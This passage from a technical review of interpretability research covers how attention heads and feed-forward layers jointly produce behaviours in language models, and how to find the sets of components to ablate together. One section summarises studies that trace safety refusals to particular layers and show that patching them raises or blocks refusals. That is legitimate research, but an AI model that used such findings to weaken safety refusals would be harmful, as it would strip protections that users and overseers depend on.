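| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the five clearest induction heads never eliminated copying, and within each family it had less effect in larger models. The effect fell from 60.8% to 4.7% and then 3.6% in GPT-2, and from 60.0% to 41.3% in Pythia. Size alone can't explain the differences, because removing the five heads had a far larger effect in Pythia-2.8B than in GPT-2 Medium, which is about an eighth of its size.

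Wang describes the larger GPT-2 models as extreme cases of compensation, which would support the claim about backup. But the comparison removed five heads from each model, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small and only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 Large. The larger model may instead divide the copying among more induction heads, all of them active in normal use. A fairer test would remove the strongest 25 heads from GPT-2 Large, which is also about 3.5%.

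The evidence of backup is clearer inside GPT-2 Small. One head in the community passes later heads the identity of the token before each position. Ablating it alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the 24 other community members that are not induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, an interaction of 57.5 percentage points beyond the sum of the separate effects. Wang reports this breakdown only for GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't show whether the interaction grows with model size.

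The control matched by layer undermines the Pythia-2.8B result as evidence that a larger share of heads takes part. Removing the community, which contained 43% of the model's heads, destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 heads from outside it destroyed only 2.9%. The layer-matched control was supposed to match the community's number of heads in each layer, but the community fills more than half of 17 layers, which left too few other heads to choose from. As a result, 222 of the control's 443 heads were community members, and removing the control heads destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

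So removing half the community, along with 221 heads from outside it, did almost as much as removing all of it. The community seems to contain most of what copying needs, but many of its 443 heads may be unnecessary, so 43% isn't necessarily the width a removal requires. The control from outside the community doesn't settle this, because its heads weren't matched by layer. They came disproportionately from layers where the community has few members, and those layers may matter less for copying anyway.

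The wide removal in GPT-2 Large damaged its predictions on ordinary text. Ablating its 184-head community raised the loss by 4.8 nats, which divides the probability of the right next token by about 120 on average. The equivalent removal in GPT-2 Small raised the loss by 0.5 nats. The 108.5% in the table means the copied block became harder to predict than the original block, which is another sign of general damage. In GPT-Neo, random removals did so much harm that Wang treats the model as a caveat rather than evidence.

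### Neurons, and cuts that don't list components

All the comparisons across sizes in that study changed only attention heads. But Wang ablated feed-forward neurons in the two smallest usable models, choosing those most strongly coupled to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the induction gain. Ablating the top 1,000, out of nearly 37,000, removed 19.5% in GPT-2 Small and 37.1% in Pythia-160M, compared with 0.1% and 5.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Feed-forward neurons therefore contribute to copying, but their contribution is spread over hundreds of them.

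Wang never ablated heads and neurons in the same run, so the study can't show whether joint interventions become more necessary as models grow. Copying also depends mostly on attention heads. Wang suggests that a behaviour that depends on feed-forward layers, such as recalling facts, would be a better test of the neurons.

The width of an intervention can also be measured by the number of directions it deletes from the residual stream. Wang deleted two directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. Every component still runs, but it can't read anything along those directions. This destroyed 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models, including 89.5% in Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. By this measure, the intervention did not need to widen with model size. But it was far from specific, because the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats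 in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models, which leaves a model close to useless.

### Above 13 billion parameters

Most direct comparisons of joint removals with narrower ones use models with at most 13 billion parameters. *Forbidden Facts* changed heads and feed-forward layers together in a 70-billion-parameter model, but to reproduce a behaviour rather than remove one. Researchers have found self-repair in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, but their tasks and measures differ too much to show whether it changes with model size.

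These experiments don't directly support any of the three claims for the largest current models. Tigges and colleagues measured their correlations only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, on tasks that small models can do. They warn that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions, may well follow different trends. The behaviours people most want to remove from frontier models may resemble these harder tasks.

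Larger models may also differ in architecture. Many recent ones use a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 and Chinchilla, by contrast, have one feed-forward block per layer. In a mixture of experts, disabling "one feed-forward layer" could mean disabling one block or dozens, and a block that the test questions don't activate may still produce the behaviour on other questions.

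## Working out how attention and feed-forward layers share a behaviour

A scan may find both an attention head and a feed-forward neuron that contribute to an unwanted behaviour. Both have to be removed if either can produce the behaviour alone, but removing one is enough if the neuron only converts the head's output. A few extra runs of the model can usually distinguish these cases.

### Three invented cases

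Let A be the signal from attention and M the signal from a feed-forward layer (A here is a number, not an answer to a question). Each is 3 in the intact model and 0 after removal, and the behaviour appears whenever the score is above 0. The interaction between the two is

interaction = fall in score from removing both − fall from removing A − fall from removing M

The table works this out for three ways of combining the signals.

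| Case | Score | Intact | Without A | Without M | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | max(A, M) − 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 |
| Additive | A + M − 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Chain | min(A, M) − 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 |

When attention heads and feed-forward layers back each other up, only the larger signal counts, so removing either one changes nothing, while removing both ends the behaviour. When they form a chain, the smaller signal limits the behaviour, so removing either one is enough to end it.

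The additive case is the easiest to misjudge, because both components have to be removed even though their interaction is zero. Removing only one leaves the score at 1, so the behaviour survives. A zero interaction means only that the separate effects add up to the joint effect. Whether both removals are needed depends on how far the intact score lies above the threshold. If the score were A + M − 4, it would start at 2, and removing either component would bring it down to −1, so removing one would be enough.

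Option A normally comes first, so the preference for answer A may be the sum of two pushes that Zhou and colleagues found, one towards the letter A and one towards the first option.

A score that records only whether the behaviour appears, as 1 or 0, can't distinguish the backup case from the additive case. In both, each single removal has no effect and the joint removal has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. A continuous score, such as a difference between two logits, does distinguish them.

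### Larger groups

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of replacing a set of components equals the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. A set of ten components therefore has 1,013 interaction terms.

Testing pairs may therefore not be enough. If two heads and a neuron can each produce the behaviour alone, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The full +3 effect appears only when all three are removed.

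Removing more components can also partly restore a behaviour. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with outputs from prompts containing other names. This cut the correct name's lead by about 4.7 logits, while doing the same to all 144 heads cut it by only 3.7. They also found both positive and negative interactions between pairs of feed-forward layers in the same model.

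Readers who compare papers need to check which sign convention each definition uses. The interaction terms in this theorem use the same convention as the definition above. But the same paper also defines an interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it, and under that definition a backup has a negative interaction.

### Telling the cases apart

For a group of heads and a later group of feed-forward layers, five runs on the same test questions are enough:

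1. Run the intact model and save every component's output.
2. Ablate the attention group.
3. Ablate the feed-forward group.
4. Ablate both.
5. Ablate the attention group again, but put the feed-forward group's outputs back to their values from run 1.

Runs 1 to 4 give the interaction. Run 5 is a restoration test, and it separates arrangements that the first four runs can't distinguish.

For example, the numbers in the chain row fit two arrangements. In a series, the head supplies information that the neuron turns into an answer, and only the neuron's output reaches the score. In a joint requirement, the head and the neuron both feed a third component that acts only when it receives both. Ablation gives the same results for either arrangement, but restoring M to 3 while A is still missing distinguishes them. It rescues the behaviour only in the series, because the third component in the joint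 requirement also needs A.

Attention may also form a partial chain, contributing to the score directly while also driving M. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish a component that passes on an earlier signal from one that amplifies or dampens it. They note that the two look identical when one replaces whole components, and they propose path patching, a form of edge ablation, to separate them.

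The next table gives the scores for six arrangements. Removing both components gives −2 in every row.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without M | Without A, M restored | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, both always active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| Backup, M active only when A is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | +3 |
| Additive | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Series | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
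| Joint requirement | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Partial chain (A + M − 2, where M copies A) | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

In the second row, restoring M means holding it at 0, its value while A was working, which reveals the loss that M had been compensating for. Gong and colleagues used the same test on the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In the last row, a partial chain has the same interaction of −3 as a series, but removing M alone leaves the behaviour in place, so the sign of the interaction alone doesn't distinguish the two.

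Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented circuit in which a head and a neuron work in series to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron, in the following layer, raises the logit of "Prize" only when both words are present. Replacing the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output doesn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

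Results also depend on the replacement. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the interaction between a component and the routes around it:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature)

δ_M is how far the replacement prompt moves the component's output, and δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. The curvature measures how far the rest of the model's response is from linear. If the two prompts are nearly the same, the interaction must be small, however the components connect.

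Heads can be ranked by the damage from replacing each head's output in a normal run, or by the gain from restoring it in a run on the altered prompt. The two rankings agree when interactions between components are small. For GPT-2 Small, their correlation was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but 0.51 on IOI with different names. For GPT-2 Medium, the IOI correlation was 0.15. Finding almost no interaction when the prompts are nearly identical is therefore weak evidence that two components' effects add up.

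### Gates in GPT-2 Small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for similar arrangements in a real model. They describe each receiving component as a gate that combines the outputs of earlier components. In an OR gate, the inputs back each other up; in an ADDER gate, their effects add; and in an AND gate, all of them are required.

They also built a toy model in which two heads send signals to one unit. The unit receives the sum x and applies a function based on ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With each head sending 1:

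- ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate. It gives 1 when both heads are active and 0 otherwise.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate. It gives 1 when at least one head is active.
- ReLU(x) is an ADDER gate. It passes on the sum.

Two attention heads could back each other up for one neuron and both be necessary for another, depending only on how each neuron responds to the sum of their outputs. Whether a head is a backup therefore depends on which component receives its output, and a head that is a backup for one behaviour may not be one for another.

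To find gates in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues ran two searches. The first, noising, uses interchange ablation to replace one edge's normal signal with its signal from an altered prompt. It finds every input to an AND gate, because losing any one of them shuts the gate, but it tends to miss inputs to an OR gate. The second, denoising, starts from the altered prompt and restores one normal signal, so it finds every input to an OR gate but tends to miss inputs to an AND gate. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

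They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver on the IOI task, with 30 repetitions per receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. These results match the theory, but the test is not fully independent because they had assigned the gate labels with the same kind of intervention.

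OR gates almost always combined components with the same role, usually in nearby layers. AND gates combined components with different roles. For instance, induction heads needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, tended to combine early and late layers, and relied more on feed-forward outputs. If this pattern held more widely, feed-forward layers would need joint changes mainly because their contributions add up, and less often because they can substitute for each other. The evidence comes from one task in one small model.

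For ideal gates, Chen and colleagues derived the smallest set of edges whose removal does the most damage: every input to each OR gate, every input to each ADDER gate, and any one input to each AND gate. This is a useful guide to removal, but a behaviour with a threshold may end before all the ADDER inputs are gone. Since any input to an AND gate will do, one can also pick the component that other behaviours depend on least.

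### From recognising harm to refusing

Researchers have traced refusal from attention to feed-forward layers in larger models. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why assistants sometimes comply with harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further (post-trained) to be an assistant.

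They measured two things about the vector that each sub-layer adds to the residual stream. The first was whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could use that vector to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The second was how far the vector moved the model towards refusing. For this they applied the logit lens to the stream before and after the sub-layer and computed

refusal evidence = log Σ_r exp(z_r) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

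where z is a token's logit, r runs over tokens typical of refusals and c over tokens typical of compliance. A sub-layer's "refusal writing" is the change it makes to this score. To isolate the response to harm, they subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs than from feed-forward outputs in all 36 models, most clearly in the early layers. Feed-forward layers mainly wrote the refusal signal, contributing more than attention in all 18 instruct models. Post-training increased the feed-forward contribution to refusal in every base-instruct pair, but it did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read.

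Post-training also seemed to move the writing to later layers. The median share of positive feed-forward writing that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23.01% to 63.86%. This result is less certain because only the instruct models received prompts in their chat format. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs identical plain text, net feed-forward writing still rose in all six, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. The logit lens may also miss refusal evidence that early layers write in a form it can't decode.

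The measured share also depends on where in the text the measurement is taken. In six models that reason in text before answering, the feed-forward layers contributed weakly to refusal at the sampled points during the reasoning, then much more strongly just before the answer began. Measuring only in the middle of the reasoning would have shown almost no contribution from these layers.

### The restoration results

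Probes and writing scores show what each kind of layer carries, but not whether one depends on the other. To test the dependence, Weng and colleagues used 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They ran the model on one prompt while a group of attention layers received outputs from the other, then repeated the run while holding a group of feed-forward layers at their original outputs. With S for the refusal evidence at the end of each run,

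T = S(attention swapped) − S(original)

B = S(attention swapped) − S(attention swapped, feed-forward restored)

T is the total effect of the swap, and B/T is the share of it that restoration blocks. If a swap raises the evidence by 10, but by only 3 when the feed-forward layers are held fixed, restoration blocks 70% of the effect. The share would be 100% if the attention and feed-forward layers acted purely in series, and 0% if their contributions were separate and additive. It would be negative if a backup responded to the swap, because holding the backup fixed makes the effect larger.

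The table compares the selected feed-forward layers with one random set of the same size from the layers after the swap. The models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Direction of the swap | Blocked by selected layers | Blocked by random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful into harmless | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmful into harmless | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmless into harmful | 69.3% | 30.0% |
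| Gemma4-12B | harmful into harmless | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma4-12B | harmless into harmful | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The table leaves out the second direction for Llama because the swap itself had no clear effect in that direction. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoration blocked only 19% and 11% in the two directions.

The random sets blocked less of the effect than the selected ones in every row, but they still blocked a good deal. In Gemma, the selected set blocked 82% of the effect and the random set blocked 74%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two sets can't account for separate portions of the effect. The random set may share layers with the selected one, or later layers may pass on what earlier ones wrote. Either way, the result is much better evidence that the effect passes through feed-forward layers in general than that it passes through the selected layers in particular.

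In another control, Weng and colleagues chose the layers on half of the prompt pairs and tested them on the other half, restoring either the feed-forward or the attention outputs at the same depths. Restoring the feed-forward outputs blocked 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring the attention outputs blocked −15.4%, −34.6% and 19.2%, in the same order. So restoring an arbitrary late sub-layer would not produce the same blocking. Llama's drop from 64% to 26.5% shows how much the feed-forward figure depends on the choice of layers.

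The generated text changed in the same way in two of the models. Qwen3-8B normally refused 11 of 100 harmless requests, 39 after the attention swap, and 14 once the feed-forward layers were restored to their original outputs. For Gemma4-12B the counts were 14, 58 and 16. In Qwen3.5-9B the swap barely changed the number of refusals, so restoration had little to reverse.

Of the three invented cases, the chain fits best, but only partly. In Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma, most of attention's effect on the refusal score went through the selected feed-forward layers. The remaining 13% to 36% took other routes, which could be direct contributions from attention or feed-forward layers outside the selected group. In Qwen3.5-9B, most of the effect took other routes.

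A partial chain should produce a negative interaction, but we can't tell from these results whether it does, because Weng and colleagues swapped attention outputs and restored feed-forward outputs but never ablated the two together. The links in this chain are also whole groups of layers. When they swapped one attention layer at a time, the feed-forward layer directly after it responded only weakly, and they suggest the response may be spread over several later ones. Testing each attention layer only with the feed-forward layer directly after it could therefore miss the connection.

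### Two kinds of refusal

Assistants also refuse when they don't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one about something fictional or otherwise unanswerable, one asking for something unsafe, and an acceptable version of each. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after extra training on both kinds of refusal.

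For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between the refused prompts and their acceptable versions. Across layers, the cosine similarity between the two average differences peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, so the two kinds of refusal share much of their representation. The part specific to refusals for lack of knowledge became prominent only in the last few layers.

Son and colleagues then ablated components in the retrained models. Zeroing late feed-forward layers reduced the knowledge-specific part more on unanswerable prompts than on unsafe ones, which is consistent with Weng and colleagues' claim that these layers help to shape a refusal. But ablating the five attention heads most aligned with the shared refusal direction weakened the signal along that direction more than ablating random heads did. In the Llama and Qwen models, most of these five heads were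 in the last fifth of the network. Some heads therefore appear to write the refusal signal as well as detect harm, so attention and feed-forward layers divide these roles only partly.

These ablation experiments measured movement along an internal direction rather than whether the model refused, and again none of them removed heads and feed-forward layers together. Because of the overlap, someone who tries to make an assistant say "I don't know" less often might also weaken its safety refusals, so a test of the change has to measure both.

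### A measured interaction between heads and neurons

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ablated attention heads and feed-forward neurons both separately and together. They studied models post-trained for medicine and looked for feed-forward neurons that support correct answers to exam questions. The interaction between heads and neurons was −1.81 in one model, AlphaMed-8B. In the others, its absolute value was at most 0.36, which is closer to additive.

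Shreyas and colleagues interpret the negative value as redundancy, but by the definition used here, redundancy gives a positive interaction. Wang calls non-additive ablations the signature of redundancy, and had found joint damage well above the sum of the separate effects. A negative value means that the damage from the two removals partly overlaps, as it does when components work in series. The interpretation affects what to change, because removing the behaviour requires changing both components if one backs up the other, but only one if they work in series.

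A negative interaction can also arise without a chain if the score has a floor. Suppose heads and neurons contribute separately to correct answers, and removing either group reduces the model to guessing. Removing the second group can't lower accuracy much further, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. One large value from one model, which nobody has yet replicated, is not enough to show that heads and feed-forward neurons usually form chains.

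## Finding the set of components to change together

When several components produce a behaviour together, ablating them one at a time is an unreliable way to find the set to change in order to remove it. Testing every set is also impossible. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and feed-forward layers, which form 12,090 pairs, 620,620 sets of three and about 1.75 quadrillion sets of ten. At a thousand tests per second, testing the sets of ten alone would take about 55,000 years.

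Testing every possible set of components is feasible only when there are few candidates. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested every subset of some circuits with up to 13 edges, which have at most 8,192 subsets. A circuit with 400 edges has 2^400 subsets, or about 2.6 × 10^120. When there are more candidates, researchers use methods that test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

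### Ranking, adding and fitting

The simplest method, top-k selection, takes the k highest-ranked components in a single-component scan. For GPT-2 Small, the scan requires 156 runs, regardless of k.

Greedy selection builds the set one component at a time. At each step, it tests every remaining component together with those already chosen and keeps the best one. Choosing ten of the 156 components this way takes 1,515 runs.

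The invented cases with signals A and M show what the extra runs can achieve. In the chain, top-k ranks both highly and uses two places when one would be enough, while a greedy search finds that the second adds nothing. In the backup case, top-k ranks both last because neither has an effect alone. A greedy search also finds no effect at first, and may stop before adding either. But once it has added one, the other shows its full effect of 3.

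Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, took a statistical approach. They ablated many random sets of components, recorded a model's output on one example each time, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

predicted output = b + Σ_i w_i · s_i

where s_i is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The weight w_i estimates what the component contributes on average while a random few of the others are missing. Adding up weights then predicts the effect of ablating any set, without running the model again.

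Shah and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components, using 50,000 to 200,000 random ablations for each. On new random sets of the same size, the fitted formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.76 with the true outputs. Predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations had an average correlation of 0.34 to 0.65, and they got worse as the sets grew. In one classifier, when the share of ablated components rose from 5% to 10%, their correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.10, while the fitted formula's fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

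The fitted formula does better partly because random sets sometimes remove both halves of a backup pair, but this has only a small effect on the weights. If each run removes 5% of the components, A's backup is also missing in only 5% of the runs without A, so A gets a weight of about 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. That is more than the zero a single ablation gives, but it would be easy to overlook in a long list. A linear formula also has no interaction terms, so it can't predict that removing the pair together has an effect of 3.

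### Departures from additivity in GPT-2 Small

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured how far the effect of changing two components together differs from the sum of their separate effects. They tested every pair of the 36 attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 Small on WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing whether a model links "he" and "she" to stereotypical jobs. They also tested every pair of the 12 feed-forward layers on prompts such as "The nurse said that".

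In both groups, the effect of changing some pairs together differed markedly from the sum of their separate effects. Yan and colleagues concluded that linear approximations, including the one that Shah and colleagues used, do not hold in general. The two findings are compatible because a linear formula can still predict the effects of random sets fairly well on average. But a search looks for sets with unusually large effects, where interactions may matter most. Neither group paired a head with a feed-forward layer, so the test doesn't show how the two kinds of component interact.

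### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Yan and colleagues then turned the choice of a set into a problem that gradient descent can solve. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains neural networks: it repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction most improves a score. It needs quantities that can change gradually, whereas a component is either in the set or out of it. So they gave each component i a mask value m_i between 0 and 1 and mixed two outputs accordingly:

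output used = (1 − m_i) · own output + m_i · output on an altered prompt

At m_i = 0 the component works normally, and at m_i = 1 the mixture becomes a full interchange ablation. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the mask changes. Li, Davies and Nadeau previously used a mask over edges in their trial on toxic text.

For gender bias, the original prompt might be "The technician told the customer that she", and the altered prompt has "he" instead. Let x be a stereotypical continuation ("could pay with cash") and y an anti-stereotypical one ("had completed the repair"). The metric is

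metric = [P(y)/P(x) after the change] ÷ [P(y)/P(x) before it] − 1

If the intact model gives y half the probability of x and the change raises that ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, the metric is 0.2. The metric would be 1 if the change made the two probabilities equal.

The search adjusts the mask to minimise

1/(1 + metric) + λ1 · Σ_i m_i + λ2 · Σ_i m_i(1 − m_i)

The first term gets smaller as the metric rises. It equals 1 when the metric is 0, 0.5 when the metric is 1 and 0.1 when the metric is 9. Yan and colleagues did not use the metric directly because it has no upper limit, and very large values would outweigh the other terms.

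The λ1 term penalises every component in the set, which keeps the set small. The λ2 term discourages mask values between 0 and 1, because m(1 − m) is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and largest when m is 0.5. Together, the two penalties push a mask value up towards 1 if it is above (1 + λ1/λ2)/2 and down towards 0 if it is below. In one run with λ1 = 0.0001 and λ2 = 0.001, this threshold was 0.55. When Yan and colleagues left out the λ1 term, the search never reached a small set. Leaving out the λ2 term led to worse sets.

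The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Run the model on a batch of prompts with the mixed outputs, and adjust the mask by gradient descent.
3. After each pass through the data, count the components whose mask value is above 0.5.
4. Stop when that count is no higher than the chosen size S. Otherwise raise λ1 and λ2 a little and continue.

Starting at 0.5 should help with backups. In the invented backup pair, A and M both start at half strength, 1.5 each. The larger one determines the score, so gradient descent weakens it until the other is larger, then weakens that one. A search that starts from the intact model and changes one component at a time gets no such signal.

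The λ2 term matters because each component must be either in the final set or out of it. In 2023, Xander Davies and colleagues proposed a learned mask without this term. When Yan and colleagues tried that method, many mask values stayed near 0.5, so rounding them at the end changed the intervention considerably. The method also often failed to reach the set size they wanted.

Gradient descent may not find the best possible set. It also needs suitable values of λ1 and λ2, which Yan and colleagues found by grid search. A fair comparison of the compute each method uses should include that search.

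### Results by model size

The table gives results for WinoGender, another set of sentences about pronouns and jobs, when each method chose 40% of a model's attention heads. A higher metric means a larger shift towards the anti-stereotypical continuation. A dash means greedy selection took too long to run.

| Model | Heads | Top-k | Greedy | Learned mask | Minutes, top-k | Minutes, learned mask |
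|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 0.0128 | 0.0140 | 0.0137 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.233 | 2.76 | 1.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 0.168 | – | 0.192 | 9.46 | 2.43 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.188 | – | 0.212 | 29.38 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 0.044 | – | 0.050 | 13.01 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.366 | – | 2.449 | 10.31 | 1.90 |

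The learned mask came close to greedy selection wherever both were run, and it beat top-k in every row. On WinoGender, its lead over top-k is 7% in DistilGPT2 and 11% to 14% in the four GPT-2 models. Yan and colleagues write that the lead grows with model size, but these figures show no clear rise after GPT-2 Medium. On WinoBias, the lead is only 4% to 7% for the same five models. WinoGender has 44 sentences, and the study describes no separate test sentences for it, so part of the mask's lead there may come from fitting it to those 44.

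The difference in speed is clearer. On GPT-2 Medium the learned mask was 1.76 times faster than top-k and 229 times faster than greedy selection, which took about six hours. On GPT-2 XL it was about 8.5 times faster than top-k. Top-k needs a separate run for every component, while the time for a learned mask depends mainly on how long the model takes to process a prompt. In the two smallest models, which have few heads to test, top-k was faster.

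Llama-3.2-1B behaved differently from the other models. With 10% of the heads, top-k beat the learned mask, 0.450 to 0.366. But top-k's score fell steadily as it added heads, to 0.366 at 40%, so heads that looked useful alone reduced the effect of the set. The learned mask's score jumped from 0.477 at 30% of heads to 2.449 at 40%, and Yan and colleagues don't explain why.

Different searches can also reach similar scores with different heads. In GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.64 between the learned mask and greedy selection, and 0.44 between the learned mask and top-k. A published list of the heads responsible for a behaviour may therefore be one of several sets that do about equally well.

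### A large effect is not a removal

These searches maximise the change in a metric, which is a different aim from removing a behaviour. The 0.212 for GPT-2 XL means swapping the outputs of 480 heads raised the ratio of anti-stereotypical to stereotypical probability by 21% on average. The metric doesn't record the starting ratio, so we can't tell from it whether the swap leaves the model nearly unbiased.

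Searches over feed-forward layers overshot in the other direction. On prompts about professions, the learned mask reached a metric of 68 million using at most 5% of the feed-forward units in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 103 for top-k. This is an impressive search result, and it took about four minutes, while top-k took more than 17 hours. But raising the odds of "he" over "she" after "The nurse said that" by a factor of millions does not remove gender bias. The model probably now has a strong bias the other way, or no longer handles the prompt sensibly.

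Removing the bias would require a metric that is best when the two continuations are equally likely, such as the absolute gap between their log probabilities. The objective would also need a term for whatever has to stay the same, because the λ1 penalty limits the number of components but not the damage they do. With the preference for answer A, that term could be the loss on questions whose right answer is A.

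### When neurons crowd out heads

The most useful finding for joint interventions came from a search that went wrong. When Yan and colleagues put heads and feed-forward units into one pool, the search selected feed-forward units almost exclusively, even when it could take only a very small share of the components. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads and 24,576 of these units, or 64 for every head. The units' combined effect on the metric was also much stronger. (Yan and colleagues call them neurons, but each one is an entry in a feed-forward layer's output vector. Neurons in the sense used here are four times as numerous in GPT-2.)

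A search meant to cover both attention heads and feed-forward layers can become a search over feed-forward layers alone. A result that contains no heads doesn't show that heads were unimportant, because the make-up of the candidate pool may explain their absence.

Yan and colleagues treated all the units in a feed-forward layer as a single component, as Xander Davies and colleagues had done. The components of LLaMA-13B are then its 1,600 heads and 40 feed-forward layers. When the search was set to find ten components, it returned eight heads, spread over layers 11 to 21, and feed-forward layers 5 and 6. In LLaMA-7B, a set of 15 components consisted of 14 heads and feed-forward layer 10.

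This joint test concerned variable binding, which is a capability rather than an unwanted behaviour. The prompts were sums such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", and the search was for components that carry the values. Swapping in their outputs from a prompt with x = 4 should change the answer from 7 to 6, while swapping in their outputs from a prompt with a minus sign should leave it at 7. This second requirement shows that a learned mask can include a simple test of specificity. Yan and colleagues don't report how the set would have done without its two feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't show that both kinds of component were needed.

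Grouping also makes the intervention coarser. In GPT-2 Small, affecting a few value vectors that favour answer A would mean replacing the output of a whole layer of 3,072 neurons. After the grouped search, one could search within the chosen feed-forward layers, keeping the chosen heads fixed, to find which neurons are necessary for the intervention. Yan and colleagues did not try this.

### Gate heads and exact set sizes

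Researchers can also fix the size of the set before learning the mask. Zou, Sun and colleagues did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), using three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten token positions, then asked the model which position had changed, with "none" as a possible answer. They were looking for what they called gate heads, the attention heads that influence whether the model names any position.

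Zou and colleagues learned a score for each candidate head and, in every run, swapped the outputs of exactly the k highest-scoring heads. When they computed how to adjust the scores, they treated each swap as if it had been gradual, an approximation called a straight-through estimator. Because the set always contained k heads, they didn't have to tune a size penalty or do any rounding at the end.

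The researchers trained one mask to suppress the behaviour by replacing heads' outputs in an altered run with their outputs from an unaltered run. They trained another to induce the behaviour by doing the reverse. They tried values of k up to 64 and chose 32, the smallest at which the chosen heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers at both suppressing and inducing the behaviour in all three models.

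Those 32 heads are 2.8% of all heads in Qwen3-4B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2% in Gemma-3-12B. But Zou and colleagues searched only the layers where the difference between the two kinds of answer developed, so the sets are less selective than these percentages suggest. The 32 heads are 14% of the candidates in Qwen and 25% in the other two models. Restricting the search to these layers still seems reasonable. In a wider search in Gemma, earlier layers contained 56% of the candidate heads but only 5 of the 32 selected for inducing the behaviour and 2 of the 32 selected for suppressing it.

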